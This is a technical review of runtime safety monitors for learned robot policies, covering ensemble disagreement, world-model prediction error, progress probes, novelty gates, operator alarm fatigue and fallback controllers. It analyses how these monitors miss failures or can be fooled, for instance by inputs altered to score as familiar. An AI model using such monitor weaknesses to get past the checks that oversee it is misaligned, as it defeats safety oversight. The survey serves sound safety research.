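An encoder that reduces an image to a few dozen numbers has to give many different images nearly the same latent state, and its training determines which differences it keeps. If a delivery robot's encoder was trained only on dry floors, its training didn't teach it to represent the sheen of a wet one, so it may give both floors almost the same latent state. Any score that depends only on the latent state will then be almost the same too. People can also alter an input so that it scores as familiar, so a novelty gate alone is poor protection against deliberate interference.

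A world model can make the same mistake when it predicts the future. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that has to avoid a rectangular obstacle. The training data contain no run in which the car enters the rectangle. When the world model predicts the result of commands that would drive the car into it, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place outside, because the model has learned to produce states like those in its training data.

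A safety filter that learns from such imagined runs also learns that driving at the rectangle is safe. Seo and colleagues therefore score the combination of state and command instead of the predicted state alone. The score still has to be high at the moment of the jump, because one step later the imagined car is in a familiar place, where the models have plenty of data and their predictions agree.

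### Imagined runs that return to the familiar

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ensemble disagreement tracks errors over a long imagined run. It uses the kind of world model found in Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method that trains a policy on imagined experience. This model normally corrects each prediction when the next observation arrives, but during imagination there are no new observations, so each prediction builds on the previous one.

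The researchers trained two versions of the model on four simulated tasks, repeating the training five times per task. In one task, a cart swings a pole upright. In the other three, a cheetah, a walker and a one-legged hopper learn to move quickly. The researchers also trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

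For each trained model, Berger and colleagues chose ten starting states with very low disagreement as familiar and ten with very high disagreement as unfamiliar. From each state, the model generated ten imagined runs of 50 steps. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the imagined body positions with the real ones, using a decoder that reads positions from the latent state.

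The error grew over the imagined runs from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the runs from familiar states, and quickly fell from a high start to the same level in the runs from unfamiliar ones. A gate that relied on disagreement would therefore have been less likely to intervene as the prediction got worse.

Part of the fall in disagreement may come from choosing the starting states with the highest disagreement, since later states will then tend to be less extreme by chance alone. But chance doesn't explain why the error kept growing as disagreement fell, or why it grew without any rise in disagreement when starting from familiar states.

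Berger and colleagues think that the imagined runs are drawn towards regions of latent space that the training data cover well. When they plotted runs in two dimensions, those that began in unfamiliar states moved towards the paths that the model's predictions usually follow. They compared this with an ensemble that predicts the state of a simulated cheetah's body directly, without a latent state. Its predictions became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty stayed high, which made the failure visible. They describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings, and have no formal account of the mechanism.

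In its imagined runs, the model also systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, possibly because the well-covered regions are those where the policy performed well. A safety filter trained on such runs might similarly predict that dangerous actions will end safely, although Berger and colleagues did not test a filter.

When the model received a new observation at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar states improved over the run. A gate that looks one step ahead from the latest observation should therefore be less exposed to this problem than one that looks 50 steps ahead. UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' filter, looks only one step ahead while the robot is running, but it learns its safety values from longer imagined runs, so the error could enter during training. Berger and colleagues suspect that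 better uncertainty estimates can't solve this on their own and that the world model has to change.

### Five models that make the same mistake

Disagreement can mislead even one step ahead. Suppose five models all predict that a car will move 1.0 metre in the next step, and it moves 1.5 metres. Each model is wrong by half a metre, but their disagreement is zero.

In general, the average squared error of an ensemble has two parts:

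average squared error = (error of the average prediction)² + variance of the predictions.

Disagreement measures only the variance of the models' predictions, so it misses any error they share. Suppose five models predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and their mean is 0.5 metres from the true value. The variance is 0.004 m², less than 2% of the average squared error of 0.254 m².

The members of an ensemble tend to disagree only where their shared training data do not determine the answer. Elsewhere they all learn the same answer, and if the world has since changed, they all give the same outdated one. Adding more models of the same kind does not help, because fifty would agree as closely as five.

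The networks in UNISafe's ensemble learn from the same recordings as the world model, and the latent states they learn to predict also come from the world model's encoder. If that encoder doesn't represent the wetness of the floor, none of them will either.

### A slippery zone

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal built a hazard for which the members of an ensemble agree on a wrong prediction. A simulated car had to avoid obstacles, and its world model was trained on 1,500 runs on normal ground. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moved one and a half times as fast as in training.

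UNISafe's score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over many positions and headings, and it was low almost everywhere, with no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone.

ACoFi, another recent filter, also failed to prevent a crash. It compares its estimate of how safe the current state is with a second estimate calculated from the next state. If the two don't match, it becomes more cautious. But both estimates come from a value function that learned from the faulty world model, so they can match and still be wrong. For several steps after the car sped up, both estimates even indicated that the car was getting safer.

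Cao and Bansal's own filter uses measured prediction error instead. It adjusts a radius based on recent errors, up to the fixed limit, and uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state to decide whether to pass the command.

For example, suppose the safety value at the predicted state is 0.40, and the fallback takes over at 0.15 or lower. If the value falls by 0.15 per unit of distance in the worst direction, a radius of 1 gives a worst-case value of 0.25 and the policy continues, while a radius of 2 gives 0.10 and the fallback takes over. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

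### Tests with an arm and a tomato

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. They first tested the arm under its training conditions. They then created mismatches by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or by delaying its observations by up to four steps.

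Under training conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the mismatches, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, which guards only against known kinds of failure. UNISafe failed even less often, but it left many runs unfinished because its score kept crossing the threshold and stalling the arm.

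UNISafe's score was therefore too low with the car and too high with the arm. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's richer observations and many kinds of contact make an ensemble more likely to disagree. If so, disagreement depends on both how complicated the task is and how wrong the prediction is.

Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more runs unfinished once they introduced the mismatches. It intervened early enough for the fallback to pull the arm back, but the policy had never learned to resume from that position. They argue that an unfinished run does less harm than a failure, because nothing breaks and the robot can try again. This is reasonable for a vase on a shelf, but it holds only when stopping is safe.

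A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers took 20 failed and 20 successful recordings of commands in each of three conditions and replayed each recording with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted a replay as a rescue if the filter prevented the original failure.

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | Many by all four filters |
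| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many by Cao and Bansal's filter and by UNISafe, few by the other two |
| Observations delayed by ten steps | Many by Cao and Bansal's filter, half as many by the next best |

The arm ran at 15 steps a second, so a ten-step delay gave the world model images two thirds of a second old. These images still looked normal, which probably explains why UNISafe's score stayed low. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, and UNISafe detected it. With only 20 failed recordings per condition, the exact proportions are uncertain. As in UNISafe's Jenga test, the replayed commands could not adapt, so this test can't show whether a policy would have completed the throw after an intervention.

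### Where measured error falls short

Prediction error is better evidence than disagreement because it compares the model's prediction with what actually happened, but it is available only after the robot has acted. A car that enters the slippery zone one step before an obstacle will crash before the filter has any error to measure.

The radius may also take several steps to respond. In the arm experiments, Cao and Bansal allowed 20% of errors to exceed the radius in the long run. Suppose a run has produced 100 small errors, the rule is exactly at its 20% target, and large errors then begin. With their settings, the radius reaches the size of the new errors only after the fourth one. At 15 steps a second, four steps take about a quarter of a second, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 27 centimetres.

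The measurement also depends on the encoder. The filter compares two latent states, and the encoder infers the "observed" one from both the new image and the world model's prediction, although Cao and Bansal call the signal grounded in observation. If the model predicted that the car would move 1.0 metre and it moved 1.5, an encoder that weighted the prediction and the image equally would put it at 1.25. The measured error would be 0.25 metres instead of 0.5. If the encoder didn't represent whatever was unusual in the image, the error could be close to zero. The slippery zone was a favourable case because it changed the car's position, which the encoder had learned to represent.

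The upper limit on the radius can also leave the true state outside the region that the filter considers. Without the limit, the filter would consider latent states that correspond to nothing physical and would intervene too often. In the simulated arm experiment, the limit was 2.0, so an error of 5 had the same effect as an error of 2, even though the larger error means that the world model is much further off.

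A large enough region helps only if the safety values inside it are right. The filter uses a value function to find the worst state in the region, and that function is learned from the world model's imagined runs. In Cao and Bansal's tests, the robot had already learned the kind of failure (hitting an obstacle, toppling a vase or dropping a tomato) and was wrong only about how soon it would happen. In that case, searching nearby states reveals the danger. For a hazard that never appeared in training, like Seo and colleagues' rectangle, the value function might rate every nearby state as safe, so even the worst of them would not trigger the fallback.

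The combined guarantee is weakest in the situations Cao and Bansal designed the filter for. It assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs (100 in simulation and 30 on the real arm). If those runs took place on normal ground, a car on slippery ground violates the assumption. The guarantee also limits only how often the error exceeds the radius, and one such step may be enough to cause a crash. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive and say that it provides no formal guarantee of safety.

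The filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds between the arm's commands.

### A familiar scene and a failing policy

All these scores can also be correctly low while the robot fails. For example, a robot arm in a familiar kitchen may put a familiar cup in the wrong place. The scene is not novel, the world model predicts each movement accurately, and the policy outputs much the same action every time.

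*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor designed around this problem. Sentinel distinguishes erratic failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, from failures to make progress, in which the policy acts consistently but does not complete the task. In the second kind, the robot may stall, drift away or carry out the wrong plan.

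Sentinel detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive plans. If a policy plans 16 actions and executes 8 before planning again, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel samples many plans each time, measures how far the two sets differ over that period, and adds up the differences during the run. In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, this score detected 99% of the erratic failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs.

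The same score caught only 44% of failures to make progress. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, a general model that can answer questions about images, and used it to assess from video of the run whether the robot would finish in time. Together, the two detected 93% of these failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the combination caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

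When the vision-language model received a single image instead of video, it labelled every run of the box task a failure. It was also slow: the model that Agia and colleagues used in 2024 took 14 seconds on average to respond. They argue that failures to make progress are less urgent than erratic ones. This is true of a robot that stalls, but not of one that steadily pushes a glass towards the edge of a table.

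### Reading progress from inside the policy

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a much faster way to measure progress. They used the activations of the vision-language-action model π₀.₅, which are the numbers its internal layers compute on the way to an action. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, estimates how much of the task remains.

The probe learns from successful runs alone, and nobody has to label them. If a run lasted *T* steps, the remaining share at step *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that would remain in a successful run of average length *M*:

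*s* = estimated remaining share − (1 − *t*/*M*).

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, so the robot has fallen behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, and being early does not count against the robot.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failed, across six tasks. The table gives the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, the researchers trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations.

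| Monitor | Learns from failed runs | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SAFE, a classifier of the same activations | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Random network distillation | No | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Entropy of proposed actions | No | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sentinel's consistency score | No | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The probe did almost as well as a classifier that had learned from 300 failed runs, and it performed only slightly worse on new tasks. The novelty score dropped much more, presumably because everything about a new task looks novel whether or not the policy succeeds. Sentinel's consistency score had worked well on the erratic failures of 2024, but here it was no better than guessing. This is possibly because π₀.₅ tends to fail consistently, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not sort the failures into consistent and erratic ones.

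Ranking runs correctly is easier than stopping failing ones in time. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe had detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end, so more than a third never triggered an alarm. Some delay is unavoidable because the score rises only after a robot falls behind. If a robot stalls when it is exactly on schedule and an average run takes 100 steps, the score grows by 0.01 per step and takes 20 steps to reach a threshold of 0.2. A naturally slow robot would also set off the alarm.

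The information about progress seems to come partly from learning to act. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π₀.₅ builds. On successful runs, it explained 69% of the variation in progress, compared with 83% for the probe on π₀.₅. The activations therefore contain useful information about progress even when the policy's actions fail.

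On a real arm, the researchers ran six tasks 20 times each and tested how well the monitors separated the steps after a failure from normal ones. They report average scores of 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for a large vision-language model fine-tuned on successful and failed runs, and 0.45 for Sentinel's consistency score. But the probe's scores on the six tasks average 0.72, not the reported 0.78, mainly because of a 0.26 for pouring coffee beans into a bowl. When the researchers left that task out of the probe's training, its score on the task was 0.84, so the 0.26 may be an error.

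Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless regard the coffee beans as a hard case, because they suspect that the policy's activations change too little to reveal a spill. Beans can spill by chance even when every action resembles those in the training data, and the spilled beans take up only a small part of the image. A robot that spills some beans and keeps pouring may also finish on schedule, in which case a progress monitor would not detect the failure.

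## Does novelty indicate danger?

A gate can also stop a robot that was doing fine. Mahato and Ren (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure.

Mahato and Ren altered the camera images of a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA and left the physical scene unchanged. The arm succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with unaltered images, but in only 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. When they shifted the colours instead, no run failed. This result is odd, because a change of colour is unlikely to have helped the policy. Still, there is no sign that the colour shift did any harm, although both alterations made the images unusual.

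### One thousand new scenes

Suppose a robot meets 1,000 scenes unlike any in its training, and its policy would fail in 50 of them. A perfect novelty detector flags all 1,000, so the gate stops the robot each time. This prevents all 50 failures, but 950 of the stops, or 95%, are unnecessary.

A higher threshold does not help if the degree of novelty is unrelated to the danger. If the gate stopped only for the more novel half of the scenes, about 25 of its 500 stops would be necessary, so 95% would still be unnecessary, and the robot would now fail about 25 times in the other half. If the more novel scenes are also more dangerous, a higher threshold reduces the share of unnecessary stops. But it can eliminate them without missing a failure only if every dangerous scene is more novel than every harmless one.

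Improving the policy raises the share of stops that are unnecessary. If better training cut the number of failures from 50 to 5, that share would rise to 99.5%.

Whether 95% is too many depends on how much harm a failure does. The gate makes 19 unnecessary stops for each failure it prevents, so it is worth having if a failure does more harm than 19 unnecessary stops and stopping is safe. That is likely for a robot that could injure someone, but not for one that sorts socks.

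### A change of colour and a wrong action

Prediction error may not fully avoid this problem. It measures what happened, which is how Cao and Bansal's filter detected the slippery zone, but it is usually a distance between latent states, which also describe the scene's appearance.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested how much appearance affects prediction error in three world models. In one test, they kept the observed outcome fixed and gave each model either the action that had produced it or the opposite action. The opposite action raised the error in all three models, so the models use the action. In another test, they kept the simulator's physical state fixed and changed only the hue of the observed image, which also raised the error.

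In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the researchers reported average increases for two of the models after a hue change and after a wrong action. The two changes altered the image's pixels by similar amounts.

| World model | Increase from colour change | Increase from wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.0498 | 0.0031 |
| JEPA-WM | 0.0174 | 0.0028 |

The harmless colour change raised the error about 16 times as much as the wrong action in one model and 6 times as much in the other. However, the researchers compared the colour change with an unchanged still scene, and the wrong action with a correct prediction of a moving one. Moving scenes already had higher errors, so the total error was higher for the wrong action than for the colour change.

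This matters because the gate applies its threshold to the total score. Suppose a still scene scores 1 and a moving one scores 10, while a colour change adds 5 and a wrong action adds 1. A threshold of 10.5 catches the wrong action in the moving scene, which scores 11, and isn't triggered by the colour change in the still scene, which scores 6. But if the colour changes while the scene is moving, the score is 15 and the gate stops the robot unnecessarily.

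The effect also depends on the colour chosen. In 233 of 256 runs of the third model, LeWorldModel, the error was higher when the block turned the same blue as the object that pushes it than when it turned an orange that was new to the task. Both colours changed the pixels equally, so a familiar colour in the wrong place raised the error more than a new colour did. Hristov and colleagues note that colour can carry information about an object's role, so some of this sensitivity may be useful.

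A sudden change of colour is arguably a physical surprise, since real objects rarely change colour. The researchers therefore also changed the hue of whole clips, using a different model and videos of physical interactions. This lowered the average error, as did darkening the whole clip, so a lasting change of appearance can make a scene score as less surprising than the original.

Hristov and colleagues then tested whether impossible events had higher errors than possible ones. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and made it either stop at platform height or keep falling.

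| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Solid platform** | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| **Opening** | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

The model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. With a threshold set on separate scenes, the score flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest on a solid platform. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing.

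Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model can contain physical information and respond to wrong actions even though its prediction error is not a reliable measure of physical surprise. They say that anyone using the error as a safety signal must validate it in the intended task and environment. Their ball experiment covered one family of simulated scenes, and no robot acted on the scores. The results therefore do not contradict Cao and Bansal's, but they suggest that a filter that works on a slippery floor should also be tested under new lighting.

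### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor's purpose is to catch the model's errors, and that researchers should judge it by how well it does so. To show how this differs from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, they simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers, using their knowledge of which images came from the training distribution, and counted how many of the classifiers' errors it would catch.

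One of their examples uses a classifier that labels 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 80.4% when the images are moderately brightened. Suppose it receives 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 of these brightened ones. It makes 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect novelty detector rejects all the brightened images, which catches 196 of the 259 errors (76%) but also discards 804 correct answers. With the strongest brightening, accuracy falls to 37.9%, so most of the rejected answers are wrong. Novelty is therefore a more useful warning when the model copes poorly with the particular change.

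The detector did best on images of objects that belonged to none of the classifier's categories. The classifier can't label such an image correctly, so rejecting it is always right. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. For robots, a new object rarely guarantees failure. A gripper that has never handled a pear may pick one up as easily as an apple.

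Guérin and colleagues object to novelty as a goal, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular detectors do not even measure it. These detectors use the internal features or the confidence of a classifier trained only to separate familiar categories. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on its features ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, because separating the three training categories had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats.

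They also object to using epistemic uncertainty for this purpose. With enough familiar data, a model's uncertainty about its parameters almost disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, detection got worse with more familiar training data.

Li and colleagues want designers to decide whether a model should handle unusual inputs or flag them. Training a classifier to be uncertain about unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable ones by more than 10%. A gate with a separate detector avoids this loss of accuracy, because training the detector does not change the policy. But when the robot runs, the gate may still stop a policy that would have handled the input.

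### Alarms tied to the task

An alternative is to count a change as important only if it makes the robot perform worse. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained policies with a guaranteed upper limit on their average cost under training conditions, where cost is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly a run went. If the average cost over *n* runs in a new environment exceeds the limit by *τ*, the probability of seeing such a bad result without a real deterioration is at most

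exp(−2*n* *τ*²).

For a robot arm that grasped mugs, a failed grasp counted as 1, a successful one counted as 0, and the limit was 0.1. If the arm fails at every attempt in a new setting, *τ* is 0.9 and two failures are enough to bring the probability below 5%. If it fails half the time, the test needs ten attempts, including five failures. If it fails 20% of the time, the test needs about 150 attempts and 30 failures.

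The researchers also tested a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles. They rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the policy's average cost. Two standard detectors, which used the policy's confidence in its choice of manoeuvre, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of new environments. The cost-based test flagged 0.1%. When a fan blew air at a real drone at up to about 5 metres per second, the depth images from its camera looked normal, but the drone's costs rose enough to trigger the cost-based test's alarm.

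This test judges an environment after several runs, so it can't decide whether to block the next command. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have to fail before the test can detect anything, and they suggest using predicted costs instead. But their drone's cost rose as it flew closer to an obstacle, so near misses also counted as evidence.

*RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) keeps the novelty score but applies it only to the parts of the scene that matter at the moment. It divides a task into relationships between pairs of things, such as gripper and cup or cup and bowl, and gives each pair its own novelty detector. Before deployment, a vision-language model compares moments from successful demonstrations and ranks how important each relationship is. The policy learns to predict this importance, and an unusual relationship triggers an alarm only if its importance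 exceeds 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on 178 runs of a real robot arm, after moving objects and placing unrelated ones in the background. Of these runs, 135 failed. Without the importance rule, the detectors flagged 116 of the failed runs and 30 of the 43 successful ones. With the rule, they flagged 79 failed runs and 5 successful ones, so it removed 25 false alarms but also 37 correct ones. In the pouring task, it removed five correct alarms and no false ones.

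Other methods did worse overall. A novelty detector for the whole scene flagged 56% of the failed runs and 49% of the successful ones. FIPER, which raises an alarm only when its two scores agree, gave few false alarms but caught at most 10% of the failures.

Applied to the 1,000 new scenes, RAFAIL's detection rates would give the following results.

| Detector | Dangerous scenes stopped (of 50) | Harmless scenes stopped (of 950) | Unnecessary share of stops |
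|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty detector | 50 | 950 | 95% |
| RAFAIL without importance rule | 43 | 663 | 94% |
| RAFAIL | 29 | 110 | 79% |

These figures are only an illustration, because about three quarters of the runs in the experiment failed, compared with 5% of the scenes here. In this example, RAFAIL, the task-based rule, makes 840 fewer unnecessary stops than the perfect novelty detector but misses 21 more failures, or one more failure for every 40 unnecessary stops avoided.

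A vision-language model can also judge unusual scenes while the robot is running. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) compare each camera image with successful demonstrations. If an image is unusual, their system passes it to the vision-language model with a normal image, a map of the unusual regions and a description of the task. The model then decides whether the anomaly is harmless, such as a fly on the table, or a failure, such as a dropped soldering iron. In their example soldering run, this filter removed false alarms but added a few misses.

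### Hazards that nobody has labelled

Defenders of novelty detection can reply that predicting failure requires knowledge the designer may not have. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers may not fully know a system's operating conditions when they design it, and that some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect. Rolland and colleagues add that a robot can depart from normal behaviour in an unlimited number of ways, whereas demonstrations of normal behaviour are available from the start.

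A detector trained on known failures may not recognise new ones. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" category that contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier later put bottles and cans in "other", but it did not do so reliably with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Similarly, a robot's failure detector trained on dropped cups might recognise a dropped bottle but not a leaking one.

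The evidence from robots is mixed. ReAP, which learns from failed runs, was hardly better than a simple novelty score on new tasks. But *SAFE* (2025) reports that novelty detectors overfitted to their training tasks. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, SAFE's own classifier, which also learns from failed runs, did much better than a novelty score on new tasks. Failures in different tasks may therefore have something in common inside the policy. However, a new task is not the same as a new kind of hazard, which these comparisons did not test separately.

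Methods other than novelty detectors can also respond to unlabelled hazards. Farid and colleagues' test detected the wind without any examples of wind, and a progress monitor can detect a delay whatever its cause. Both respond to a hazard's effects, however, so they need time and may not respond until the robot has suffered some harm. A novelty score can respond before the robot acts, if the hazard looks unusual.

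RAFAIL also learns without failed runs, but its designers have to restrict it to a list of relevant objects. If the list omits hands and a person reaches into the workspace, none of its detectors measures the hand directly. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that RAFAIL may miss failures involving anything outside the list. To ignore irrelevant novelty, designers have to judge what is relevant, and they can be wrong in situations they did not foresee.

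A designer can make false alarms less disruptive without making this judgement by choosing a milder response. If slowing down is a tenth as disruptive as stopping, 950 unnecessary slowdowns are as disruptive as 95 unnecessary stops. The robot could then stop only when there is further evidence of failure. Römer and colleagues suggest adjusting the alarm rule to how serious a failure would be, and recommend raising an alarm on either of FIPER's two scores alone if a failure could endanger people or damage expensive objects.

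### When operators stop listening

False alarms also affect the people who supervise the robot. Research on alarms in aviation, industry and hospitals describes a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who hear many false alarms respond more slowly, ignore some alarms or switch them off. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true.

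An operator who did this with the perfect novelty detector would respond to about 50 of its 1,000 alarms. If the operator could not tell which alarms were serious, only two or three of those 50 would involve dangerous scenes. People often have other information, which may explain why the effect does not always appear. Christopher Wickens and colleagues found no clear sign of it in a 2009 study of air traffic controllers, who can check an alert against the traffic on their screens.

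There seems to be no comparable study of people who supervise a robot with a novelty gate. Existing experiments show only how often the alarms would sound. Mahato and Ren trained a monitor on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the steps before a failure. Within failed runs, it ranked a step shortly before the failure above an earlier one 97% of the time. But when its threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images, it averaged 3.3 warnings per run on those runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy often failed even with unaltered images. At 100 runs a day, though, an operator would face about 330 warnings, so a monitor that predicts failure can be as tiring to supervise as one that detects novelty.

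An automatic gate can stop the robot without an operator's agreement, but somebody usually has to restart the robot, and that person may be able to raise the threshold or turn the gate off. With the gate off, the robot would fail in all 50 dangerous scenes, so a less sensitive gate that caught only 29 of them would prevent more failures if its operators left it on.

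## When is suppressing the output itself dangerous?

If a machine is safe while it stands still, a needless stop only wastes time, but on many machines stopping can cause an accident.

| Machine | What happens if its motors stop | What a safe fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with joint brakes | It holds its position | Usually nothing more |
| Walking humanoid | It falls | Keep balancing, or soften the fall |
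| Drone | It falls | Hover, then land somewhere clear |
| Car in traffic | It comes to rest in its lane | Brake, keep steering and leave the lane |

Locking the joints worked as a protective stop in the experiment above because brakes can hold a fixed arm in place without power. An arm without brakes drops its load when it loses power. Even an arm with brakes should release rather than lock if it has pinned someone's hand to a table.

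A drone that cuts its motors 10 metres up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. To hover instead, it needs running motors, a charged battery and a good estimate of its own position. A car stays stable when it stops, but it may stop on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine.

A walking robot has very little time to respond to a predicted fall. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* describes a monitor that predicted every fall of a simulated humanoid in advance. Under the hardest pushes, however, its high-confidence predictions came an average of only 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. A robot that issues 50 commands a second can issue 29 in that time, and the researchers suggest using them to make the fall less harmful.

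### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

The Simplex architecture, which Jäger and colleagues used on their delivery robot, pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to violate a safety condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. A car's simple controller might only be able to brake within its lane, which is enough if braking still works when it takes over.

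*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, expresses this condition using three sets of states. In the safe set, nothing has gone wrong yet. In the recoverable set, the fallback can still bring the system back to normal without leaving the safe set. In the trigger set, the monitor raises no alarm. The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set.

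A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. At 10 metres from an obstacle, it is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable. A monitor that waits until then is, in the paper's words, "late by construction". If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks, so the switch has to come at least 15.4 metres before the obstacle.

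The same paper requires the fallback to have more control authority than the policy, because otherwise it can't undo what the policy has done. If a policy can accelerate a robot harder than the fallback can brake it, a short burst of bad commands may take the robot out of the recoverable set.

The designer also has to know where the recoverable set ends. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop, and a monitor built for dry roads would switch too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to find the boundary. Engineers can calculate a switching condition in advance, so each check takes little computation, but this can make the system overcautious. Or the machine can verify commands as it runs. This takes more computing time, so some designs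 store a safe manoeuvre in case the check doesn't finish.

A novelty score has no built-in connection to any of these sets. An unfamiliar object can produce the same score whether it is 100 metres ahead of a car or 5. A novelty gate therefore needs some other assurance that its fallback will work when the score triggers it.

### Keeping a way out at every step

One way to provide that assurance is to have the planner always keep a fallback plan. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this with model predictive control, in which a planner computes a short sequence of commands, executes the first and then plans again. Along with its normal plan, the planner keeps one that would take the robot to a recovery set within *T* steps. When the monitor reports a failure, the robot carries out the fallback plan from the previous step.

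The paper proves that if such a plan exists at the start and the monitor raises no alarm, one will exist at every step until the failure. The robot then stays within its limits throughout and ends in the recovery set. The proof assumes that the fallback begins at the moment of failure, so the guarantee no longer applies if the monitor misses the failure or reports it late.

Keeping a fallback available also restricts where the robot can go. Suppose a delivery drone flies at 5 metres per second and its fallback is to land on open ground within ten seconds. It must then stay within 50 metres of a landing place. It could not cross a river 120 metres wide, because in the middle it would be 60 metres from either bank. The planner would send it on a detour even if it never needed the fallback.

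*SCRAMPPI* (2026), a more recent planner of this kind, samples many command sequences, keeps those that leave an emergency manoeuvre possible and averages them. Since an average of safe commands can be unsafe, the planner checks the result separately and, if it fails, tries the first command of the best single sequence. Once recovery begins, the time limit counts down and does not restart at each step, because otherwise the robot might never finish recovering.

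The driving monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects a command if the predicted future is unsafe or if the car could no longer complete its mission. Its fallback slows down and follows the lane, so the car may still complete its mission after an alarm.

### Alarms that come too late to help

Most robot policies do not plan a way out, so an alarm may come too late for any response to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran vision-language-action models on simulated arm tasks and saved the full state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. They restarted the runs from each saved state up to 16 times. The policy either continued directly or first ran a recovery script, in which the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and pulled back. They counted a state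 as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

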